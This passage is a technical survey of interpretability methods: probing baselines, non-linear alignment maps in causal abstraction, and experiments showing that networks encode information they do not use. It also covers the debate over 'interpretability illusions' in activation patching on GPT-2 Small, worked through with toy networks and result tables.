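
| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random tags | Code length: real tags | Code length: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
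| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163,000 bits | 267,000 bits |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85,000 bits | 470,000 bits |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103,000 bits | 612,000 bits |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to send. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten sizes of probe. Accuracy was higher for the random tags at eight of those sizes, but the real tags had the shorter code at all ten. The variational method also removes units that a probe doesn't need. It left 33 to 75 units in each hidden layer for the real tags and 137 to 481 for the random ones.

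Measuring description length makes the choice of probe matter less, but the choice still matters because Alice and Bob must agree on a type of probe and a way to train it. A short code also doesn't show that the network uses the information. In the toy network, *h*₂ would give *b* a very short code even though that unit is idle.

### What untrained networks yield

Another check is to probe an untrained layer. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word embeddings through a context layer with random weights. A linear probe on that layer predicted part of speech with 96.3% accuracy, almost the same as on ELMo's trained second layer (96.6%), although its selectivity was lower (20.6 against 31.4). A probe can do well on a random layer because the layer mixes information about neighbouring words into each activation without destroying what was in the embeddings.

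Voita and Titov found similar results on a larger dataset. Accuracy was 91.3% from the embeddings, 95.7% from random layers above them and 97.8% from the first trained layer. The online code lengths were 462,000, 294,000 and 192,000 bits, respectively. So by either measure, more than half of the apparent benefit of context required no training above the embeddings.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such comparisons should be routine statistical tests. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it ran a great many tests without correcting for their number. The paper proposes running the whole analysis again on copies of the network with random weights, then calculating

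*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) ÷ (1 + number of random networks).

If none of 100 random networks matches the real one, *p* is about 0.01. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 0.048.

*Dead Salmons* compared BERT with 100 copies that had random weights. Linear probes could tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones at every layer of BERT much better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. When the probes predicted part of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The paper also probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of named places, this time keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an *R*² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end of the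 network, while trained layers preserved or slightly improved it. The final trained layers clearly beat the random baseline.

The paper notes that a layer that fails this test may still contain the information. The embeddings may have supplied it, and random layers may have passed it on. The test therefore addresses whether training added anything a probe can read, which is a narrower question than whether the information can be decoded. It covers the training of the whole model or only of the upper layers, depending on which weights the researcher randomises.

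*Dead Salmons* calls eliminating such false positives "a low bar". Even when a trained network scores higher than every random one, several incompatible explanations can still fit it. According to the paper, causal methods have this problem too.

### An alignment map that does the algorithm's work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) extended the debate to causal abstraction. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation as its alignment map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function.

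The toy network shows what can then go wrong. It outputs *a* and ignores *b*. Consider a roundabout algorithm for the same task:

*S* = *a* × *b*, then *y* = *S* × *b*.

Because *b* × *b* is always 1, the answer is always *a*. The network doesn't compute *S*. But suppose we describe its hidden layer by two new coordinates, *u* = *h*₁ × *h*₂ and *v* = *h*₂. We can recover the original values, since *h*₁ = *u* × *v* and *h*₂ = *v*. Take a base input with *a* and *b* both +1, and a source input with *a* = +1 and *b* = −1. Under the algorithm, swapping in the source's *S*, which is −1, should change the answer to −1. In the network, we replace *u* with −1 and keep *v* at +1. Then *h*₁ = *u* × *v* = −1, so the network outputs −1, as expected.

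The same is true of every other pair of inputs, and of swaps of *b*. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore 100% for an algorithm that depends on *b*, even though the network doesn't use *b*. The map multiplies by *b* when we translate back. Patching along a single direction can't achieve this, because with this base and source it can lower the output from 1 only as far as 0.

Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists for any algorithm and any network under five assumptions:

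- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

They prove that transformers with random weights almost surely meet the second condition, if one ignores rounding. The third condition can in theory fail in language models, but it seems to hold in practice.

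The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. It starts by recoding the activations so that each new coordinate alone identifies the whole activation. This is possible because there are uncountably many real numbers with which to label only countably many activations. Any coordinate assigned to a variable therefore determines that variable's value.

Swapping a coordinate between two inputs usually produces a combination that no single input would give. The map must translate this combination back into an activation, and whoever builds the map can choose one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The third assumption ensures that there are enough such activations to use a different one for every combination. Every swap succeeds because these choices build the algorithm's answers into the map.

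### Aligning untrained language models

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it by training. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find such maps, using reversible neural networks as the alignment maps. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose the answer.

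They tried to align this algorithm with Pythia language models of four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger ones learned the task. In models with random weights, non-linear maps reached 100% IIA at every size. These models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, and the map must have supplied the ability to do it. For the largest model, an eight-layer map scored close to 100% throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

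They also repeated the hierarchical equality experiment. With rotations, IIA had again dropped by the third layer. This drop had seemed to show where the network stopped keeping the two comparisons separate, but it disappeared with non-linear maps. However, IIA for one incorrect algorithm, which stores only the first object, stayed at about 50% even with non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps' limited capacity, so the maps that researchers can train fall short of the one in the proof.

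One defence of causal abstraction is that the map in the theorem is an extreme case of overfitting, as Sutter and colleagues say. A map fitted to some inputs should have to work on others. Their trained maps did work on ordinary new examples, but IIA was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Testing on held-out data can therefore reveal a map that carries out the algorithm itself, but only if the data differ from the training data in a way that matters to the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard's proposal to judge an alignment by its predictions in new cases is a stricter version of the same requirement.

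### Linearity as an assumption and as a hypothesis

Restricting maps to rotations blocks the construction in the proof, but it also assumes that networks store variables in linear subspaces. The argument for linear probes only partly supports this assumption, because it concerns a single processing step, whereas the later layers together can respond to an activation in very complicated ways. Sutter and colleagues argue that if researchers allow any map, every algorithm fits, but if they allow only linear maps, they assume part of what they wanted to find out.

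The main reply is that linearity is an empirical hypothesis, which can fail. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect IIA only after full training, and their scores roughly followed the model's success at the task. The eight-layer maps did as well before the model had learned anything as they did afterwards. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they can't justify it formally. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

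The number of dimensions also matters, since even rotations could raise interchange intervention accuracy in random networks with very wide hidden layers. A linear fit is much better evidence if the same search fails on untrained copies of the network and the fitted map works unchanged on a new kind of input.

### Codes that a linear map would miss

Some networks seem to store information non-linearly. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to memorise a list of tokens and repeat it. In the smallest networks, with 48 or 64 hidden units, the researchers found that tokens at different positions shared directions and differed in magnitude. They call this an onion representation because the tokens form layers of different sizes. They had expected each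 position in the list to have its own linear subspace.

The number 3.7, for example, stores the digits 3 and 7 at different scales on one number line. Someone who knows the scheme can recover both, but replacing the number with another replaces both digits at once. Similarly, any direction in the onion crosses several layers, so no linear subspace contains just one token. Larger networks, with 128 or more hidden units, did learn a separate subspace for each position, although the paper finds these compatible with onion-like mechanisms too.

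Other examples are less clear. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. They also cite a reply that the linear hypothesis only ever required features to combine by addition and scaling, not to have one dimension each. A circle lies in a plane, so a linear map with two dimensions can still patch it, but a linear map can't patch the onion as easily.

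A linear search may therefore find nothing because the network lacks the variable, because it stores the variable nonlinearly, or because the researcher chose the wrong variable. The last happened with the board squares of Othello-GPT, a model trained on Othello moves. A more flexible map could recover a nonlinear code like the onion, but it could also recover variables from a network with random weights.

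## Experiments in which networks carry information they do not use

The toy network carries *b* without using it because we built it that way. Whether training produces such networks is an empirical question that we can't answer by limiting the complexity of probes.

### Early evidence from language and images

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode a property that is useless for their training task. Their networks read two sentences and judged whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard collection of about 393,000 such pairs, they kept only the 70,000 or so in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so tense can't help a network classify them. They trained other networks on an equally large sample of mixed tenses, then probed both sets of networks for tense.

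For one recurrent network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after training on the past tense alone and 82.9% after training on mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%. The same comparison gave 78.8% and 79.5% for whether the subject was singular or plural, and 75.5% and 76.1% for the object.

Much of this information came from word embeddings trained earlier on other text. When the embeddings started at random instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But accuracy stayed above chance, and it was still nearly the same whether tense had varied in training (63.8%) or not (63.1%).

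In a synthetic version, the network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a *c* into a random half of the strings. The *c* had nothing to do with the answer, but a probe could detect its presence well above chance.

These experiments show that the networks did not need the property, but they may still have used it. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might still react to a present-tense verb, and no one intervened to check. The automatic sorting by tense also agreed with existing labels only 89% of the time, so some variation in tense probably remained.

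Elazar and colleagues used concept erasure to remove six properties from BERT's final layer, one at a time, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before erasure, it was right 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
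| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes found phrase boundaries more reliably than grammatical relations, but erasing phrase boundaries did no damage. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage was close to zero.

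That correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with six properties only a rank correlation of almost 0.9 would be statistically significant. The erasures also differ greatly in size. Erasing grammatical relations removed nearly all of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations. The result for phrase boundaries is more convincing, but it applies only to the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target word from BERT, as in its training, erasing phrase boundaries did the most damage in the middle layers. BERT may use this information there and then carry it to the last layer.

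Image classifiers gave a similar result. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) grouped the units of four networks by how selectively and how strongly they respond to a class, such as a kind of bird. Probes could identify the class from units that respond mainly to other classes, but the network still recognised the class after those units were removed. Removing units that were both selective for the class and highly active did the most damage.

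### Information that later stages pass over

A pendulum's position and speed are enough to predict its next position and speed, so a network can make this prediction without calculating the pendulum's energy. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network on this task and found that a linear probe could read energy from its hidden layer almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 1.00. They then patched the hidden layer along the probe's direction, replacing its value there with the value from a state with a different energy. The correlation between the change in the network's prediction and the difference in energy was −0.01, and the patch altered the prediction no more than patching a random direction did.

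They found the same in Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter model that other researchers had trained to simulate physical systems such as fluids. A probe could read kinetic energy with an *R*² of 0.92, but the correlation after patching was only 0.06.

Liao and Cao conclude that the training objective determines whether a network uses energy. As evidence, they report that the same patch had a strong effect (a correlation of 0.97) when the output was how far the pendulum would swing. But that output came from a new component, which they trained on the frozen network's activations. The result shows that the new component could use the energy information, not that the original network would have used it if trained differently. One of their systems also fits the pattern poorly. When a network was trained to predict the next state of a wave, a probe could read energy from it with an *R*² of only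 0.13. The 0.99 they list for waves came from a network with an energy-related objective.

Another of their tests used twelve networks trained on a task that offered a misleading shortcut. Probes read the relevant quantity perfectly from all twelve, but six relied on the shortcut and were right only 14% of the time on unfamiliar data, while the other six were always right.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, had a more specific hypothesis to test. They trained transformers to find one digit of a number *N* when it is written in base *B*. The digit at position *D*, counting from 0 on the right, is

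⌊*N* / *B*ᴰ⌋ mod *B*.

For *N* = 255, *B* = 16 and *D* = 1, the formula divides 255 by 16 to get 15.94, rounds down to 15, and takes the remainder after dividing by 16, which is 15. The three main networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on new combinations of number and base. At the token for *D*, a linear probe could read *B*ᴰ with an *R*² of 1.00 and *N*/*B*ᴰ with an *R*² of 0.96. It looked as if the network worked through the formula there and passed the quotient on.

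To check this, Darade and Thorat replaced only what the answer positions read from that token with values from a prompt that differed in one of the three numbers. When *N* or *B* differed, the networks gave their original answer every time. When *D* differed, they gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. If the token had been passing on the quotient, a different *N* or *B* should have changed the answer too.

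This is better evidence of non-use than a failed intervention alone, because the same patch worked almost perfectly when *D* changed, which shows that it reached a working connection. Darade and Thorat do not claim that the network never computes the quotient. The answer positions receive *N*, *B* and *D* by mostly separate routes, and the study does not establish how those positions combine them.

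The object-counting study, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found unused information in a transformer that counts between one and ten black shapes on a grid. The transformer divides the image into patches, keeps a token for each, and collects the information for its answer in an extra CLS token. In the final layers, a probe could read the count with more than 90% accuracy from the token for a patch containing a shape, but replacing that token's activation with one from an image with a different count did not change the answer.

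The architecture partly explains this. Only attention can move information from a patch to the CLS token, so if the classifier uses only the CLS token, whatever a patch contains after the last attention step cannot affect the classification, just as *h*₂ cannot affect its network's output.

A probe could also read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers. The paper suggests that attention is still writing new information into the CLS token in the middle layers, which could cancel the patch's effect.

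### When the verdict depends on the intervention

In a balanced string of brackets such as ([{}]), each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open, known as the top of the stack. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on such strings and looked for three variables: the top of the stack, the depth (how many brackets are open), and the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure.

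A probe identified the top of the stack perfectly. Probes for depth and distance were less accurate, and their predictions correlated with the true values at 0.67 and 0.35. At each closing bracket, the second layer directed about 98% of its attention to the matching opening bracket. On harder versions of the task, blocking this connection reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection reduced it by 1.4. Removing the depth directions from the residual stream had no effect on those versions. In the basic version, removing the two main distance directions also had no effect, though removing two random directions reduced accuracy by 20 percentage points.

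Sharma and colleagues conclude that the network's behaviour depends much more on the top of the stack than on depth or distance. But even for the top of the stack, removing its direction from the residual stream had a much smaller effect than blocking the connection. The difference between the variables is therefore partly due to the use of two kinds of intervention.

In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues instead removed the probes' directions from the vectors that determine where the network attends. Attention to the correct bracket fell by 78 to 89 points, which suggests that the network does use those directions to find the bracket. The probes read the final layer, after attention has been computed, so removing the directions there may have come too late to affect it. However, the appendix describes no random control, and removing 8 of the residual stream's 64 dimensions at random had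 cut accuracy by 49 points.

Choosing the right directions is also difficult in a large language model. *Decodability is Not Causality* studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged factual statements under instructions to answer incorrectly. The direction of a truth probe had a causal effect, since removing it from one layer changed the model's "True" or "False" answer on 18.1% of statements.

The researchers then tested which parts of that direction were responsible for its effect on the model's answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of 16,384. Removing the 16 features best aligned with the probe's direction changed 6.8% of answers, about a third of the full effect. The researchers also ranked features by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Removing 16 features that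 ranked highly on both alignment and sensitivity changed 12.1% of answers, compared with 0.7% for random features. But removing the 16 best-aligned features changed the probe's output more than three times as much as removing the 16 that ranked highly on both.

A feature can align with the probe's direction and still matter little if it is rarely active. When the researchers also accounted for how active each feature was, they found 16 features whose removal changed 17.6% of answers. Only three of these were among the 16 features best aligned with the probe. The probe helped to find what the model uses, but its weights were not enough on their own.

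The whole direction has an effect, so this is not a case of decodable information that the model does not use. Removing even the features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6% of answers. The study covers one layer of one model, and the effect was mostly to turn "True" into "False" (86 of 90 changes in one sample) rather than to make the answers more accurate.

### States that matter although a probe reads them poorly

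A network can also use information that probes have trouble recovering. In the object-counting transformer experiment, one image has two shapes, A and B, and another has only A. The patch showing A looks the same in both, but copying its middle-layer activation from the two-shape image into the one-shape image changes the answer from 1 to 2. At those layers, probes could recover the count from such patches only weakly.

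A small change to the toy network shows how this can happen. Suppose the output is *a* × *b* and all four combinations of inputs are equally likely. Reversing *h*₁ now always reverses the output, but a probe that predicts the output from *h*₁ alone will be right only half the time, because *h*₁ carries just one of the two factors in the product.

The middle-layer patches may likewise carry information that contributes to the count, such as whether there is another shape elsewhere. This would fit the finding that copying one shape's activation from an image of three shapes into an image containing only that shape raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. The probes may also have missed some of the information in the patches, because they were trained on only 750 images and each activation has 768 numbers.

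BERT shows a similar mismatch across layers. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target word, they could extract coarse part-of-speech information accurately only towards the last layers, but erasing it around layer 3 did some of the greatest damage to BERT's predictions. Researchers who chose a layer by probe accuracy would have missed this early effect.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compared steering with a simple way of reading activations in 72 combinations of task and language model. It steered with function vectors, which researchers extract from a model's activations on examples of a task and add back to make the model perform it. It read activations with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an earlier activation to see which words score highest. In ten combinations, steering worked but the logit lens did not find the answer, and in three the reverse was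 true. On the task of naming a country's capital, one Llama model was right 88% of the time under steering, while the logit lens found the capital at most 5.6% of the time.

However, the logit lens only tests for the answer. A function vector might carry something like an instruction to name the capital, which a trained probe might be able to read. Steering also doesn't show what the model normally uses.

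### Why unused information persists

Training does little to remove information that does no harm. In the toy network, the training signal that reaches *h*₂ is the output's error multiplied by the weight on *h*₂. That weight is zero, so gradient descent never changes how the network computes *h*₂. Many developers add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but a probe can often read the information just as easily from the smaller values that result. Sharma and colleagues trained their bracket networks without weight decay.

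A transformer's residual stream also preserves the results of earlier computation. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave language models sequences generated by a process with a hidden state and studied how the models predicted the next item. They found that earlier layers contained information about the relevant algorithms, but the later computation bypassed it.

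Wide layers can make a quantity readable before any training. Darade and Thorat could decode the intermediate steps of their formula from networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as after training. The raw inputs alone don't explain this, because a linear regression on *N*, *B* and *D* reached an *R*² of only 0.25 for *B*ᴰ and 0.50 for *N*/*B*ᴰ. But even with random weights, each of the network's hundreds of units computes a different nonlinear function of the inputs, and a probe can often find a weighted sum of these functions that comes close to the target. How the prompt splits numbers into digits may also help.

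Width also affects how much irrelevant information remains after training. In the string task, Ravichander and colleagues tried recurrent networks with between 10 and 600 units. The smaller networks did the task just as well, but the irrelevant *c* was harder to detect in them.

Sometimes the probe detects a correlated variable that the network does use, as when it predicts *b* from *h*₁. Ravichander and colleagues point out that probing can't show which of several correlated properties the probe has detected. The correlation also makes such information hard to remove without also removing something the network needs.

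Other information is useless where the researcher finds it but useful elsewhere. A language model predicts the next token at every position, using the same weights each time. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, choose one activation and divide the training signal, the gradient of the loss *L*, into three parts:

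∇*L* = ∇*L*(direct) + ∇*L*(pre-cached) + ∇*L*(shared).

The direct part comes from the activation's effect on the next token, and the pre-cached part comes from its effect on later tokens through attention. The shared part changes what the network computes at the activation's position without passing through the activation, because every position uses the same weights.

Rofin and colleagues tested this on sequences whose first half is random and whose second half repeats the most frequent token or tokens from the first. Knowing the most frequent token so far doesn't help predict the first half, but ordinary networks tracked it there anyway. When the researchers blocked the pre-cached signal and gave the two halves separate weights, this information was much harder to read with probes.

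They also found that probes of Othello-GPT read a board square better when its contents affected which moves were legal next. For squares that had no such effect, the direct signal's contribution was indistinguishable from zero, while the pre-cached and shared contributions were both positive.

The model needs pre-cached information for a later token, so a researcher who measures only the next token after an intervention would wrongly call that information unused. Weight sharing, by contrast, can put information in places where the model never uses it. Darade and Thorat suggest this may be why the quotient appears at the token for *D*.

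### Counterexamples and rates

One clear counterexample is enough to show that a network doesn't necessarily use the information that can be decoded from it. The number-and-base networks provide one, at least for the route from the token for *D* to the answer. The final-layer patches in the counting transformer provide another.

These cases can't show how often the inference from presence to use fails. In most of them, researchers trained small networks on tasks chosen to make the relevant variables explicit. Liao and Cao acknowledge that predicting the next state from the full current state is the worst case for finding a network that uses energy. Sharma and colleagues note that their tasks depend on retrieving a single token, and that tasks combining several variables might show a smaller gap. To estimate the failure rate, researchers would need to choose a sample of variables and models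 without knowing the results in advance.

The evidence from pretrained language models is more mixed. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether four models encode which broader category a concept belongs to. Linear methods recovered the category with an accuracy of roughly 0.5 to 0.9, depending on the model and subject. The directions they found influenced word predictions relatively strongly in two Llama models but often only weakly in Qwen3 14B, so the models differed in how much they used the information that could be decoded from them.

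Weak effects are hard to interpret. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied recurrent networks that solve puzzles such as mazes. Removing the directions its probes identified had about as much effect as removing random directions, while interventions on whole states had much stronger effects. The networks clearly depend on these states, but the probes did not find the directions they depend on. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) probed language models for an animal they were about to name. The probes had some success, but swapping the features they identified between prompts had little effect on which animal the model named. The paper notes that if several features carry the plan, an experimenter would have to find and change all of them to produce a strong effect.

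## How a successful intervention can work through a pathway the network does not use

Because a probe can find information that a network ignores, researchers usually use patching to test whether the network uses it. If patching part of an activation changes the output as predicted, the network seems to have been using that part. Makelov and colleagues argue that this inference can fail when the part is a direction chosen from the whole space of activations. The patch may create a state that no input produces, and the output may change only because of how the network responds to that state.

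Makelov and colleagues show that patching can change a unit that is always 0, if the patch acts along a direction that also includes a unit whose value varies. Patching the constant unit alone has no effect, which is why patching had seemed safer than steering in this respect.

### Disconnected and dormant directions

Suppose a layer's activation affects the rest of the network only through a weight matrix, *W*. The nullspace of *W* is the set of directions that *W* maps to zero, so moving the activation along them changes nothing downstream. The rowspace is the set of directions perpendicular to the nullspace. Every activation is the sum of a nullspace part and a rowspace part, and only the rowspace part affects the rest of the network.

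Makelov and colleagues call a direction causally disconnected if changing the activation's projection on it never changes the output. Every direction in the nullspace is disconnected. They call a direction dormant if swapping in the projection from another ordinary input almost never changes the output much, although some other value would. A direction can therefore be dormant for one set of inputs and active for another.

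Patching along a direction works only if the two inputs' activations differ along it and changing the activation along it affects the output. A single direction can meet both conditions by combining a disconnected direction, along which the activations differ but which does not affect the output, with a dormant direction, along which the activations do not differ but which would affect the output if changed.

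### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input, a number *x*:

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*), then *y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃ = *x*.

The first unit varies with the input, but its output weight is 0, so it is disconnected. The second has an output weight of 2 but is always 0, so it is dormant. The third carries *x* to the output.

Now patch from an input *x*′ into *x* along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mixture of the first two units. The projections of the two activations differ by (*x*′ − *x*)/√2, so the patch adds (*x*′ − *x*)/2 to each of those units. The hidden layer becomes

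((*x* + *x*′)/2, (*x*′ − *x*)/2, *x*),

and the output is 2 × (*x*′ − *x*)/2 + *x* = *x*′. The network behaves exactly as if its input had been *x*′, although *h*₃ still holds *x*.

With *x* = 1 and *x*′ = 5, different patches give these results:

| What the experimenter patches | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
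| *h*₁ and *h*₂ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

The mixture gives the right answer for every pair of inputs, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%, and testing it on new pairs would not reveal the problem.

A real model could contain the same arrangement if *h*₁ and *h*₂ belonged to one component and *h*₃ bypassed it. Patching one direction inside the component would then change the answer completely, even though patching the whole component would do nothing. If the direction makes an angle *α* with *h*₁, the patch changes the output by 2 cos *α* sin *α* × (*x*′ − *x*), which is largest at 45 degrees. A search for the direction with the largest effect inside this component will therefore find the equal mixture of *h*₁ and *h*₂. Makelov and colleagues prove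 that an equal mixture is best whenever the dormant direction has the same value on all inputs.

### The indirect-object task

The main experiment uses GPT-2 Small, which completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of how the model does this. At the last token, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal to the residual stream that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. "Name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 use the signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) in layer 8 sits between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found it contributed little. The signal seems to pass around it in the residual stream, much as *h*₃ passes around the other two units.

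Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn one direction for name position in the 3,072 hidden activations of that MLP and another in the 768-dimensional residual stream after layer 8. They trained on two sentence templates and tested on a third, with new names, objects and places. In the test, they patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. A successful patch should make the model answer "John".

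They measured success mainly by the logit difference, the logarithm of the odds that the model gives "Mary" over "John". It averages about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1. A decrease of 0% means the patch had no effect, 100% means it removed the preference for "Mary", and more than 100% means the model came to prefer "John". They also counted how often the prediction flipped.

| What they patched | Decrease in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
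|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its rowspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its nullspace part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its rowspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its nullspace part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

A decrease of 46.7% would take the odds for a typical sentence from 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Patching the whole MLP instead slightly increased the model's confidence in "Mary".

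The MLP's output weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so their nullspace has at least 2,304 dimensions. The learned direction had a nullspace part of length 0.65 and a rowspace part of length 0.75. The nullspace part distinguished the two name orders much better than the rowspace part did. Patching the nullspace part alone can't affect the output, yet removing it from the direction eliminated most of the effect. Patching the rowspace part alone still had an effect of 13.5%, so that part was not perfectly dormant.

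Makelov and colleagues also looked at what the MLP added to the residual stream along the direction the name movers' attention is most sensitive to. This contribution normally hardly depended on the order of the names, but it depended strongly on the order after the patch.

The MLP might store name position in more than one dimension, in which case a single direction would miss most of it. But a learned 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP did only slightly better, with a decrease of 62%. Splitting each of its directions into a nullspace part and a rowspace part, then patching all 200 resulting dimensions, reduced the effect to 17%. Patching *h*₁ and *h*₂ together has no effect in the three-unit network for the same reason. When both parts are free to take their natural values, variation in one no longer moves the other.

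In another control, they replaced the weights in a copy of the MLP with random ones, trained DAS on the copy's activations, and added the resulting change in its output to the output of the real MLP. The direction DAS found in the copy reduced the logit difference more than the original direction did. The random layer had learned nothing about names, but it received the name-position signal from the trained layers before it and could write to directions that the trained layers after it read. An effective direction in an MLP may therefore reflect the layer's place in the network more than anything the layer computes.

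### A direction that passes the same checks

The residual-stream direction did much better. Makelov and colleagues used the nullspace of the weights through which three name-mover heads read from the last token, because no direction in the residual stream at this point lies in the nullspace of every later component. Removing the part of the learned direction that these heads can't read reduced its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

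The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Of all the earlier heads and MLPs, only the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified wrote different values to it for the two name orders. These results provided evidence about which components write the signal and which read it, in addition to the evidence from the patch's effect on the answer.

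Makelov and colleagues recommend learning directions in the residual stream, because every earlier contribution at a token position has to pass through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and looks for subspaces that carry little information about one another, instead of those with the largest effect when patched.

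In the 2024 conference version of their paper, Makelov and colleagues go further and argue that the validated directions can't be dormant, because no signal can bypass the residual stream. This argument isn't enough by itself, since the hidden layer of the three-unit network is also a complete bottleneck, yet *h*₂ is dormant. The checks on what writes to and reads from the direction are better evidence.

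### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed DAS. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, which keeps the word.)

They first apply the rowspace test to *h*₃, the unit that Makelov and colleagues think really carries the signal. In the three-unit network, the rowspace contains only multiples of (0, 2, 1). The direction (0, 0, 1) therefore splits into a rowspace part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a nullspace part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). With *x* = 1 and *x*′ = 5, patching along the rowspace part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test even the *h*₃ direction is an illusion.

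But the figure of 1.8 depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula assumes a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Using it unscaled multiplies the effect by 0.45², or 0.2, so the output rises by 0.8 instead of 4. Makelov and colleagues define the test as patching the subspace that the rowspace part spans, which requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling the vector to that length gives an output of 5, so *h*₃ passes, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the failure worse.

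The correction doesn't fix the test for this network. The rowspace part of the mixture (1, 1, 0)/√2 also points along (0, 2, 1), so the mixture passes too. Without rescaling, the mixture gives 2.6 and does better than *h*₃. Either way, the test can identify the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory only if *h*₁ and *h*₂ form a separate component. The rowspace of that component is *h*₂ alone, and patching *h*₂ does nothing. The GPT-2 experiment resembles the case with a separate component, because it tested the MLP separately from the residual stream around it.

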